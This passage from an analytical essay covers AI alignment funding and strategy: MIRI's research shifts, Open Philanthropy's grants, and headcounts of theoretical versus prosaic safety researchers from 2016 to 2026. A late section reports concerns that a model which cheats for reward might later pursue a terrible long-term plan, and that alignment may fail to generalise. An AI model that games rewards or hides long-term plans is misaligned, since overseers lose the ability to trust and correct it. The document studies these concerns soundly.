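While AAMLS was stalling, MIRI came to think its target scenario, AGI that shares features with present-day machine learning, was more likely. MIRI explained in its 2017 strategy that this was because its senior staff had moved towards shorter timelines. AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough, which suggested that fewer breakthroughs were needed to get from current methods to AGI. Money and talent were also flowing into the field. MIRI still put a medium-to-high probability on there being no AGI by 2035, but it now gave moderately more weight to an earlier date.

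MIRI had come to think that AGI was more likely to resemble current systems, which on its own was a reason to put more effort into AAMLS. It put in less because its estimate of the agenda's usefulness had fallen further than the odds had risen. If MIRI had raised the chance of AGI resembling current systems from 40% to 50%, but cut the chance that AAMLS would help in that case from 20% to 5%, the overall chance that the agenda would help would have fallen from 8% to 2.5%. These figures are invented, but MIRI did describe a rise in the first chance and a fall in the second.

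MIRI put most of the freed effort into a new research programme, which it began in 2017 and whose results it kept private. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the programme's most ambitious aim as finding "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". MIRI wanted a replacement for gradient descent that would be as broadly applicable but transparent from the start. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas, mostly in the programming language Haskell. MIRI also continued its work on Agent Foundations.

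The programme was a bet on an architecture that MIRI hoped to invent, so it was not prosaic research, even though it used experiments. At first sight, it seems odd that MIRI moved towards such a bet just after concluding that AGI would probably resemble current systems.

MIRI wanted to influence which AGI designs developers chose, instead of adapting its research to the designs they were likely to choose. Soares thought that even major progress in making current systems more robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align. MIRI (2017) set out the resulting plan in its December fundraiser. It did not expect that developers could align most kinds of AGI after building them, unless they accepted delays of several years, so the leading developers would have to choose designs that were easier to understand. MIRI would help by working out what such designs looked like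 and sharing its findings with those developers.

A planner should value such a bet differently from an ordinary hedge, which is useful if another architecture happens to win. MIRI's programme was useful only if its researchers found the new foundations in time and then persuaded developers to adopt them. If the chances of these were, say, 20% and 10%, the programme would have a 2% chance of success. Shorter timelines reduce both chances, because researchers have less time and developers have already invested more in current methods.

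Persuading developers would probably have been the harder step. Soares said the new foundations did not need to match machine learning on computing efficiency or speed of development. That made the research problem easier, but a company in a race would have had to accept a slower method for the sake of safety. In the same statement that called for steering developers, MIRI said no existing project met all its standards for building AGI responsibly.

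The programme solved a staffing problem. Agent Foundations had needed unusual mathematicians who shared MIRI's taste in research, whereas Soares believed the new work could use good engineers from many backgrounds. MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, mostly engineers, and by late 2018 it had a net gain of two. A change in how quickly returns diminish drove this allocation, since an institute that has run out of suitable people for one kind of work may do better to start another, even if the first is more promising per person.

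MIRI withheld results partly because they might help others build AGI sooner, and partly to spare researchers from weighing the risks of every publication. As a result, outsiders could no longer check the work, a drawback that MIRI's announcements mention only in passing. Soares acknowledged that most people outside MIRI would consider the work of no practical interest and that the evidence of progress lay mostly in abstract arguments. He was still confident, and wrote that none of the researchers expected the work "to die soon".

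### From research to policy

Two years later MIRI gave up on the project as a main focus. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep giving it most of their effort. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. They stopped partly because the work was going too slowly to be worth continuing, given how soon AGI might arrive.

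An estimate of usefulness combines three probabilities, and the chance of finishing in time fell most clearly. Some staff still had hope for the underlying theory and stayed to rescue the projects, while others left or tried different experiments. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about three and a half times what it spent in 2017, so the programme had not failed for lack of money.

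MIRI's leaders remained as pessimistic about most other proposals as before, and did not conclude that the prosaic researchers had been right. They had a point, because the failure of one approach does not make another easier. It does make the other relatively better, so someone who had been unsure which of the two to support should then move towards prosaic work. MIRI's leaders considered both close to hopeless, so the comparison did not help them much.

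Other planners can't easily learn from MIRI's failure. Nobody should repeat the attempt if the theory was flawed, but another group might succeed if MIRI merely executed it badly. A pilot is worth more when outsiders can learn from it, and MIRI's privacy policy meant that they heard the work had failed without seeing most of the evidence.

MIRI pursued more than one kind of research throughout these years. Some of it was method-independent. Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, which concerns reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of them prosaic. MIRI warned that its published work was not representative of its research as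 a whole, so nobody can calculate its split in 2020 from its list of papers.

After 2020, MIRI continued to support both Agent Foundations and what remained of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for a better plan. In 2023 they chose one that put policy and communications ahead of research, and they explained it publicly in January 2024. Its main objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

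MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. It had also found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected, including at a United States Senate forum where the majority leader opened by asking for everyone's probability of doom. Neither change concerned the choice between the prosaic bet and the hedge. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they had expected, and suggested that dangerous AGI might need few or no further algorithmic advances. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years.

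Policy work can be worth funding because it can give research more time. If a theory needs fifteen years and AGI is nine years away, adding theorists may not get it finished in time, but a ten-year halt would. MIRI made the same connection, saying that alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time unless policy gave the field longer. But the argument depends on a halt being achievable, and MIRI described its policy efforts as very unlikely to succeed, though less unlikely than the alternatives. One MIRI staff member publicly dissented, arguing that MIRI had a greater advantage in research over the medium and long term, and that it should direct more of its research toward technical standards for regulators.

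The Agent Foundations team left MIRI during 2024. At the end of that year, MIRI was building up a technical governance team, which studies how governments could limit and monitor AI, and planned to hire more governance researchers and communications specialists in 2025 (MIRI 2024). It was also preparing a book, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. By then MIRI, the institute best known for alignment research that doesn't depend on a particular AI method, no longer made that research a priority, though it still believed that nobody knew how to align AI built with current methods.

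### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI unusually hard to evaluate, so in 2016 it organised a review. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months, weighted towards the work of newer staff. This was a sensible way to estimate marginal value, because a grant would pay for additional researchers, and recent hires were a better guide to their likely output than the founders.

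According to Open Philanthropy, four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty. Two of its four technical advisers and one or two of the eight outside academics read each of the four written papers. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the remaining result, an early account of logical induction, because it was still confidential. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

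The review assessed progress and relevance separately. On progress, reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for one paper that few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, their reaction was weak evidence either way, but Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to asking them.

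The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. This consensus did not cover how likely that scenario was, so a funder who gave it a 10% chance could accept the consensus and still support MIRI generously for the sake of the other 90%. But even outside that scenario, the advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risk, and those who thought it might help expected progress to be difficult.

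Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. The review left Open Philanthropy with reservations about the research, so it gave $500,000 instead, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget.

It gave several reasons for not giving nothing:

- Its assessment was uncertain. MIRI had studied the problem for many years while few others did, and of the four advisers Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about its work.
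- MIRI was likely to attract less money from traditional sources than most other safety research, so if its work was better than it looked, a grant would be especially valuable.
- MIRI brought in people who would not otherwise have worked on AI risk, and its pessimism about standard methods added variety to the field.
- Its research might improve, particularly since part of the team was starting on AAMLS.
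- It had described the alignment problem early and in detail, and its staff had given a lot of time to the review.

Only some of these reasons support funding MIRI as a hedge. Open Philanthropy could equally have thanked an institute that studied neural networks for its past work and for taking part in a review, so the $500,000 does not show how much it thought method-independent research deserved. The hope for AAMLS was even a reason to expect MIRI to work more on current methods.

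Open Philanthropy said it could have defended any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year, and that it chose the one that would most accurately signal its attitude. Signalling matters to a large funder because other donors copy its decisions. But a grant sized to send a signal may be too large or too small for the work it funds. Two or three more theorists, if they had been able to work together, might have contributed more than their share of the team's headcount.

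### Why the grants to MIRI grew

In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years. It said it would probably need to see a stronger case for the research, impressive results from AAMLS, or some other new benefit. AAMLS produced no impressive results, but in October 2017, after only one year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

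The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's work. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical, but it now saw a more robust case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other safety research.

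That was a change in estimated usefulness, and it rested heavily on one reviewer's opinion. A funder who keeps asking experts will eventually find one who is enthusiastic. If each of a dozen experts has a 5% chance of being enthusiastic about worthless research, there is a 46% chance that at least one will be. This review is more persuasive than that calculation suggests, because the result was new and the reviewer was unusually well qualified. Even so, funders in this position should record how many experts they asked before getting a favourable answer.

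The second reason was that Open Philanthropy had made several more safety grants by late 2017. In 2016 it had made few, and a large one to MIRI might have looked like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over everyone else's. The additional grants made it less worried about giving that impression.

The share formulas also imply that a hedge should grow with the main bet. If a funder's grants to prosaic work grow from $1 million to $9 million and it wants to keep 10% of the total as a hedge, the hedge should grow from about $110,000 to $1 million, even if nobody's opinion of the research changes. Open Philanthropy's stated reason was about appearances, not diminishing returns, but either reason makes a hedge easier to justify when the main bet is well funded.

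Open Philanthropy explained the next two grants much more briefly. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) says that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy added money to this grant in November 2019. It gave the same explanation for the February 2020 grant.

| Award | Amount | Period | Average per year | Stated basis for the amount |
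|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 | Accurate signal of a mixed opinion |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 | Review of logical induction; more safety grants elsewhere |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 | Combined judgements of a committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 | Combined judgements of a committee |

The 2019 grant was in addition to the 2017 grant, so the yearly averages overlap. MIRI (2020) calculated that the 2020 grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant totaled $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021.

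That is about three and a half times the yearly amount of the 2017 grant, although Open Philanthropy's published opinion of MIRI had barely changed. Nearly all of the increase came from MIRI's own growth. Its expected budget was also about three and a half times its 2017 spending, while Open Philanthropy's share had risen only from about half to 60%. When a funder pays a roughly constant fraction of an institute's budget, the institute largely decides the size of the hedge. But part of MIRI's growth depended on Open Philanthropy's money, so the grant and the budget were not independent.

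The larger grants also paid for a different kind of research than the reviewers had examined. Open Philanthropy evaluated Agent Foundations in 2016 and logical induction in 2017. By 2019 MIRI's largest project was the private search for new foundations, which outside experts could not assess in the same way. Ten months after the 2020 award, MIRI announced that this project had largely failed. General support lets an institute change direction without asking permission, which is useful when nobody knows what will work, but a funder that wants a particular split has to check periodically how its grantees spend the money.

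Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists the 2020 award at $6,243,750 in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020). The remaining $1.46 million was due to come from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, but Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him and other funders supplied the money. Counting only Good Ventures' records would understate the hedge by almost a fifth.

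### The grants to CHAI and OpenAI

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. The grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in 2016.

Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* (2016) says little about which architecture CHAI's research would suit. The planned topics, which included learning human values from behaviour, text and video, and the structure of those values, could support either bet. The case for the grant was that a centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and build careers in it, and would help establish the subject within computer science. Open Philanthropy also recorded a 50% chance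 that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its advisers.

Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, so MIRI could not compete with CHAI in attracting researchers. The difference in their funding therefore partly reflects an estimate of which would attract more researchers, not only doubts about theory.

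The OpenAI grant is even harder to classify. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years, eight times as much per year as MIRI would receive that autumn. It expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Good Ventures noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI research. Open Philanthropy was betting that OpenAI would matter and that a board seat would be useful. It did assume that a laboratory working mainly with current methods might build something dangerous, but most of the money did not fund alignment research.

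How a planner treats this one grant changes the apparent split completely. Taking the yearly value of the three grants in effect at the end of 2017:

| How much of the OpenAI grant counts as safety research | MIRI's share of the three grants |
|---|---|
| All of it ($10 million a year) | 10% |
| A fifth of it | 29% |
| None of it | 53% |

The fifth is an invented figure. Open Philanthropy also had other safety grantees, so none of these percentages is its overall split. But they show that someone could use the same three grants to accuse it of either underfunding or favouring method-independent research.

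### Calls for work on deep learning

The grant to CHAI came up for renewal in January 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2021) records a new award of $11,955,246 over five years to expand research and student training, which more than doubled the yearly amount. The main reason was still to increase the supply of researchers.

Later that year Open Philanthropy took a more direct position on architecture by calling for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems. Theoretical research that assumed no particular architecture had no obvious place in that call, though Open Philanthropy could still support it by other means. Its 2025 call for technical safety research also focused largely on language models and similar systems, with some room for theory.

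A higher probability that current methods would lead to transformative AI is enough to explain much of this shift, because the 2016 review had already concluded that Agent Foundations would be of little use in that case. With the earlier illustrative estimates for prosaic work and HRAD, and separate logarithmic returns for each, raising that probability from 50% to 80% cuts HRAD's share from 17% to 9%.

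So the change in the odds would roughly halve the hedge. To justify a larger cut, a funder would also need to believe that theory had become less useful or that good applicants had become scarce. Both were plausible after 2020, when MIRI's main project had failed and MIRI was scaling back. A funder with no strong theoretical group to support might reasonably end up with a smaller hedge than its own estimates imply.

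Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It still follows worldview diversification, but that policy does not protect a hedge within a single cause, so staff must decide whether to keep one each time they issue a call for proposals or make a grant.

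## Counting how the field was divided between 2016 and 2026

A planner who has worked out how large the hedge should be also needs to know how large it already is. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a 2023 index of research programmes, opens by arguing that nobody can improve an allocation of resources without knowing the current one. The existing counts sort researchers by topic or employer, not by the architecture they assume, so a planner has to reclassify the researchers.

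The two most useful counts describe 2025. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), by Stephen McAleese, lists 67 active organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimates that they had 604 full-time-equivalent staff. McAleese made what he called an intuitive guess of each organisation's staff after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the year to November 2025 and divides the field into about 70 research agendas. It lists roughly 800 papers and posts and gives a rough staffing range for most agendas. Both counts include work that is not strictly alignment, such as testing what models can do.

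### One year, several answers

McAleese's list has three active organisations under agent foundations (CORAL, Dovetail Research and Orthogonal), with eight people in total. He treats MIRI's technical research as having ended in 2024. Those eight are 1.3% of the 604 people he counts, but other ways of counting the same year give quite different shares.

| What is counted in 2025 | Method-independent | Total | Share |
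|---|---|---|---|
| People at agent foundations organisations | 8 | 604 | 1.3% |
| The same, leaving out AI companies and universities | 8 | about 380 | 2.1% |
| The same, adding company post-training teams | 8 | about 1,100 | 0.7% |
| People, with half of each mixed group added | 25 | 604 | 4.1% |
| People, with mixed groups counted in full | 42 | 604 | 7.0% |
| Organisations | 3 | 67 | 4.5% |
| Papers and posts | 47 | about 800 | 6% |

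**The boundary of the field.** The largest uncertainty in the total is whether to count company staff who adjust trained models to improve their answers. Arb Research puts more than 500 people in this category, nearly as many as in McAleese's whole list. They work on getting models to do what people want, which is alignment as defined here, and the 2017 experiments with human feedback would certainly count. One reason to exclude them is that much of their work also improves the product. Including them halves the method-independent share, while leaving out universities and the large AI companies raises it to about 2%.

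The rule for counting mixed work matters more. Six groups on McAleese's list do research that could apply to either current or unknown methods: CHAI, two groups that study interactions between several AI systems, two interdisciplinary groups, and one that studies human values. Together they have 34 people, four times as many as the agent foundations organisations. A planner who assigns each group to its main topic gets a method-independent share of 1.3%, while one who counts all six as method-independent gets 7%. Counting half of each group as method-independent is a reasonable stopgap, but reading what the six published in a year would give a better answer and take only a few days.

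**The unit.** Counting organisations overstates the hedge because theory groups are small. Counting papers and posts also gives a higher share than counting people. The 47 in the table come from six of Arb Research's agendas:

- agent foundations (10 outputs)
- natural abstractions, a theory of how any mind forms concepts (10)
- formal models of how future AI will behave, including whether it will accept correction (10)
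- "high-actuation spaces", which looks for ways to infer an AI's goals whatever hardware it runs on (7)
- the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents (6)
- tiling agents, which studies how an AI could modify itself without losing its goals (4)

Three more agendas with 18 outputs look equally theoretical, but they concern neural networks or assume that developers will keep using something like today's training. A planner who sorted by method instead of architecture would include them and count 65 outputs, or 8%.

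Output counts also depend heavily on a few prolific people. In 2022, McAleese found that about 80 people had posted over six months on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The number who wrote *x* posts was roughly 80 / *x*^2.3, which gives 80 people with one post, 16 with two and 6 with three. The most prolific author by far was John Wentworth, who does theoretical work on natural abstractions. His posts raise theory's share of the output, though he is only one researcher.

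Counting by money would probably give theorists their lowest share of any measure, because experiments need computing power as well as salaries. If a theorist costs $200,000 a year and an experimentalist costs $500,000 including computation (both invented figures), eight theorists among 604 researchers receive about 0.5% of the money. Real figures are hard to assemble. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) records public funding of about $4.6 million in 2023 and 2024 for five small programmes that study neural networks, but its figure for evaluations is only "Tens of millions?". Arb Research dropped funding figures in 2025. Any split by money would therefore depend mostly on guesses about the largest items.

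People are the best unit for most planners, since a shortage of suitable people usually limits theory. Arb Research's staffing ranges provide a check on McAleese's figure. Arb's estimates for five of the six method-independent agendas total 7 to 43 people. It gives no estimate for the sixth, agent foundations, but names eight researchers. If agent foundations has ten, the six agendas have 17 to 53. The ranges for the whole field add up to at least 1,600 people at the low end and 3,400 at the high end, counting some people several times because agendas overlap. The method-independent share is then 1–2% at both ends.

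### Three dates

Nobody counted the field's researchers in 2016. One researcher recalled at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015, and another estimate gives about 30 for 2017. McAleese's 2025 model gives more than 100 for 2016, but only because it counts every organisation at its current size from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. McAleese accepted that the early figures were too high. His previous model, in which each organisation's staff grew steadily from its founding, gave fewer than 50 for 2016.

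By August 2016 MIRI had six people working on its main Agent Foundations topics. Its five people on AAMLS count towards the prosaic bet instead. If up to four people elsewhere were also doing method-independent work, the total doing such work was six to ten people in a field of 30 to 50.

For 2022, McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* gives 277 technical researchers, with a range from 99 to 558. Ten were at MIRI, and another 80 were in a miscellaneous group of independent researchers, students and people on training programmes. The total number doing method-independent work was about ten if none of those 80 did it, and about 30 if a quarter did. This is the least certain of the three estimates, because some of MIRI's ten were working on what remained of its private research programme.

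| Date | Technical researchers | Method-independent | Share | How the method-independent group is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 30–50 | 6–10 | 12–33% | MIRI staff on Agent Foundations topics, plus up to four elsewhere |
| 2022 | about 300 | 10–30 | 3–10% | All MIRI researchers, plus up to a quarter of the miscellaneous group |
| 2025 | about 600 | 8–42 | 1–7% | Agent foundations organisations, plus anything from none to all of six mixed groups |

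The 2016–17 totals come from recollections and McAleese's older model, and the later totals come from his two counts. The ranges are wide enough that the share may not have fallen between 2022 and 2025. The fall since 2016 is much clearer, because the top of the 2025 range is below the bottom of the 2016–17 range.

Arb Research thinks the field is growing by around 20% a year, close to McAleese's 21%. If that growth continued, the field had more than 700 people by the autumn of 2026. Eight theorists would then be about 1.1% of it.

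### A smaller share without fewer people

The method-independent group was probably no smaller in 2025 than in 2016. On the narrowest counts, it grew from six people to eight, but its share of the field fell from 20% to 1.3% because the whole field grew from about 30 people to 604.

The trend since 2022 is less clear. The narrow count fell from ten to eight when MIRI's Agent Foundations team left. Even if it had stayed at ten, its share would have more than halved, from 3.6% to 1.7%, because the field grew. Part of the drop may also not be real, because the 2025 list covers organisations and can miss people who leave one to work alone. Scott Garrabrant, who developed Cartesian frames at MIRI, still appears in Arb Research's 2025 list as the first author of a paper on causality.

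It matters to a funder whether theorists were leaving the subject or their number held steady while the field grew. If they had been leaving, they might have stopped believing in the subject, and more money would then be a poor remedy. A steady number is little evidence of the quality of their work. To keep a constant share, however, the hedge would have had to grow as fast as the rest of the field. At 20% of 604 people, it would have had about 120 researchers in 2025. Few such researchers exist, so a funder who wanted that many would have to train most of them first.

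### Where the growth came from

New organisations account for most of the growth that McAleese recorded. About 240 of the people on his 2025 list, or 40%, worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later. Only one of those people worked at an agent foundations group. The largest new organisations were the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 people, METR, with 31, and Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, with 29.

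Governments and companies wanted to know what existing models could do, and only people who worked with those models could tell them. There was no comparable demand for theory. The number of people working on evaluations rose from a little over 60 in the 2023 index to more than 100 in its successor a year later. This part of the shift would have happened even if no alignment researcher had changed their mind about how transformative AI would be built.

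**Hiring by AI companies** is harder to measure, and McAleese's figures for it are almost certainly too low. By his count, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had 55 safety researchers in 2022 and 85 in 2025, and Meta added five, for a total rise of 35, about a tenth of the field's growth. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people instead of 30. Another noted that OpenAI had about 3,000 employees, so McAleese's 15 safety researchers there would be 0.5% of its staff. If the 500 or more people in post-training teams also count, and most of them joined after 2022, company hiring accounts for more than half of the growth.

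Training programmes probably helped keep the split lopsided. MATS, which places newcomers with experienced researchers, had about 6 mentors and 31 fellows in the summer of 2022, roughly five fellows per mentor. Mentors mostly teach what they do themselves. At that ratio, a field with 50 experimental mentors and two theoretical ones would train 250 experimentalists and ten theorists, even if the applicants would have been happy with either. More funding cannot change this quickly when senior researchers are scarce. Dovetail, which runs a fellowship in agent foundations, is an exception, but it has only about five staff.

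**Funders' priorities** pushed in the same direction. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research offered $40 million across 21 areas and focused largely on language models. That call came too late to have caused the fall, which had mostly happened by 2022, but the 2021 call for work on deep learning may have contributed. The counts don't show how many theorists applied for funding and were rejected, so they can't separate a lack of funding from a lack of candidates.

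Researchers who changed their minds can directly explain only a little of the shift. The field never had more than a few dozen method-independent researchers, so even if all of them had switched, they would be few compared with the roughly 570 people it gained after 2016. Changes in what newcomers chose to study could matter far more. A mathematics graduate who would have studied decision theory in 2016 may have chosen interpretability in 2023 because there were large models to examine and jobs examining them. Counts of people by organisation can't distinguish that person from someone who never considered theory.

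Opinion also moved away from technical research as a whole. According to the 2024 review, the careers charity 80,000 Hours made AI governance researcher its top recommendation, after four years of ranking technical safety research first. McAleese counted about 100 people in non-technical safety work in 2022 and 500 in 2025. If the total includes these non-technical workers, the eight people at agent foundations organisations make up 0.7% of the field.

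### Asking researchers what is neglected

Researchers may think an approach with few people working on it deserves no more, so a low headcount does not show that they consider it neglected. Arb Research consulted researchers only about accuracy, asking ten people in AI safety to read the draft and then 50 technical researchers to check the parts nearest their own expertise.

A survey on neglect would do better to sample each kind of researcher separately, and report their answers separately, than to draw names at random. A random sample of 100 of the 604 people on McAleese's list would contain one or two from an agent foundations organisation on average, and would have about a one in four chance of containing none. The answers would mostly measure what people who study current models think of theory. Researchers tend to favour their own subject, so the most informative answers would come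 from experimentalists who want more theory and theorists who want less.

Questions about "neglected approaches" should also mention architecture, because researchers could agree that the field neglects unusual ideas and still want all of those ideas tested on current systems. AE Studio, a software company, has about 15 people on a "neglected approaches" programme that looks for promising experimental ideas others have overlooked. Two of the three outputs Arb Research lists for the programme are about language models.

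### Errors and omissions

McAleese's estimates for individual organisations contain errors larger than the whole agent foundations group. An early version of his 2025 list included Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at CHAI said it had about 18 people working on technical safety, not the 10 on the list. A commenter noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, and calculated that if the pattern continues, the true number for 2025 is 50–100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people. If he missed theorists and experimentalists at the same rate, their shares of the field would not change.

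Comparing one year's review with the next is also risky. The 2024 review gave a figure of more than 1,000 people working on improving the outputs of trained models, and the 2025 review gave more than 500. There is no sign that half of them left, and both figures could be true because each is only a minimum. The number of links rose from about 300 to about 800 over the same year. Growth of 20% would have brought it to only 360, so most of the increase came from a more thorough search.

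The count of papers has a similar problem over a longer period. According to *Understanding AI Alignment Research*, as quoted in a comment on McAleese's 2022 estimate, the combined number of Alignment Forum posts and preprints rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Forum posts increased much faster than preprints, so some of the apparent growth in research may come from people writing up more of their work informally.

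Software helped compile the 2025 review, not always reliably. AE Studio complained that the review linked to three of its papers under titles that did not exist, and it suspected that a language model had invented them. The links went to real papers, so the number of outputs did not change, but a planner should probably open the papers before classifying them rather than rely on the titles listed in the review.

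Universities are the largest gap. McAleese suspected that safety research there had grown faster than at the new organisations he was counting. According to its *Methodology*, the 2025 review collected preprints whose title or abstract contained "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", along with all papers by about 120 known researchers. It would probably miss a computer scientist who makes neural networks more reliable without using those words. It would probably also miss an economist who studies how to delegate decisions, or a logician who studies reasoning with limited computation, although their results might hold for any architecture. Leaving out the computer scientist makes the method-independent share look too high, while leaving out the economist and the logician makes it look too low. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

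The counts also miss private work. Companies keep some safety research to themselves, and most of it presumably concerns the models they sell. MIRI withheld the results of its largest project between 2017 and 2020, so a count of papers from those years would have missed much of the work on unknown methods. Arb Research used only public information and admits that its count mostly captures work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. Early theoretical work often doesn't start from such a problem, since its aim may be to find out what the problem is.

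These omissions make the exact share unreliable, but McAleese is unlikely to have missed a large group of full-time theorists. To bring the method-independent share in 2025 back to 20%, he would have had to miss about 140 of them and nobody else. A planner can therefore be fairly confident that the share is below 10%, but shouldn't base a decision on whether it is 1% or 4%. To follow the trend, the planner should keep using the same list of organisations and the same rule for mixed groups, and revise the figures for earlier years whenever either changes.

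## Deciding how large the hedge should be now that language models lead

A funder in 2026 might put the chance that transformative AI comes from current methods at 80%, the top of the 60–80% range. If leverage is equal and nothing transfers between the two kinds of work, the logarithmic rule assigns the hedge 20% of the field's effort. Method-independent work gets less than half that share, and MIRI, which once did most of it, has moved to policy. People who want more theory mostly argue that prosaic research misses the hardest problem, or that theory would help with neural networks too. Skeptics doubt that theory will be ready in time, or expect AI to do it later.

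### Arguments for more theory

In 2022 Soares reviewed a range of research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting a "hard bit" of alignment. He expected an AI system's abilities to start generalising very widely at some point, a change he calls the sharp left turn. He thought its alignment would not generalise as well, and that many of the properties that had kept it safe would probably break. In his previous post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that almost nobody was working on the technical challenges he considered most central, such as how to aim an AGI at anything at all. He said this neglect was a big reason for his pessimism, and that he did not think alignment was extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level.

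If Soares is right, prosaic research is less useful than it looks, even if advanced AI is certain to come from current methods. With an 80% chance that it does, the earlier illustrative estimates give HRAD about 9% of the effort. Dividing both estimates for prosaic work by four, to allow for work that misses the hard part of the problem, raises HRAD's share to 29%.

Current models give some support to part of this worry. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) before founding Resolution, a large new theory organisation. He told 80,000 Hours that he saw no strong argument that a model which cheats in small ways for reward would become good once it realised it could carry out a terrible long-term plan. But researchers can work on that problem while studying neural networks, for instance by checking whether trained honesty survives as a model becomes more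 capable. If more of them did, prosaic work would become more useful again, and HRAD's share would fall back towards 9%. Soares's argument therefore supports changing what prosaic researchers study at least as much as it supports a larger hedge.

John Wentworth, who studies natural abstractions, posts a plan for alignment around the end of each year. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2023) wants to start by clearing up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, so that researchers can interpret an AI's internals with methods that keep working in new situations. They would then look through the AI's concepts for a good alignment target and redirect its internal search process towards that target. *The Plan − 2025 Update* says the plan has not changed much since.

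This theory is meant to help with neural networks as well as unknown designs. If half of it is useful in the prosaic scenario, the logarithmic rule gives it 40% of the effort instead of 20%. Whether half is realistic depends on how well the theory works in practice. In the original version of *The Plan*, Wentworth expected most of the work of understanding to go into crossing the gap between theory and practice, though he thought only the first few crossings would be very hard. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update*, his mathematics handled approximation badly until late 2023, when a result called natural latents basically solved the problem. He then began working on the gap itself, and eventually aims to build a product whose users would provide feedback. A successful product would be the kind of evidence that Dewey looked for in HRAD and could not find.

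Vanessa Kosoy wants theory because it could provide assurance that tests can't. Her learning-theoretic agenda seeks a mathematical theory of agents that learn with limited computing power, and Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* presents it as necessary for AI that is safe and reliable at scale. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy hopes that researchers will eventually use the theory to prove that an alignment protocol works under well-defined assumptions. Such a proof would cover every situation that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has tested.

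In her proposal, Kosoy asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, to hire a third researcher at her group, CORAL. The proposal raised nothing. This looks like a missed opportunity in such a small field, though donors may have judged that the theory would never apply to a real machine, and CORAL may have found the money elsewhere.

### Betting on brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes is preparing for one alternative to language models, brain-like AGI. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that such systems will have explicit reward functions and that their alignment depends critically on how people design those functions. He thinks the human cortex learns largely from scratch, while evolved circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce all motivation, including concern for others. If so, engineers who copied the learning part without a good substitute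 for those circuits could build a very capable system that didn't care about people.

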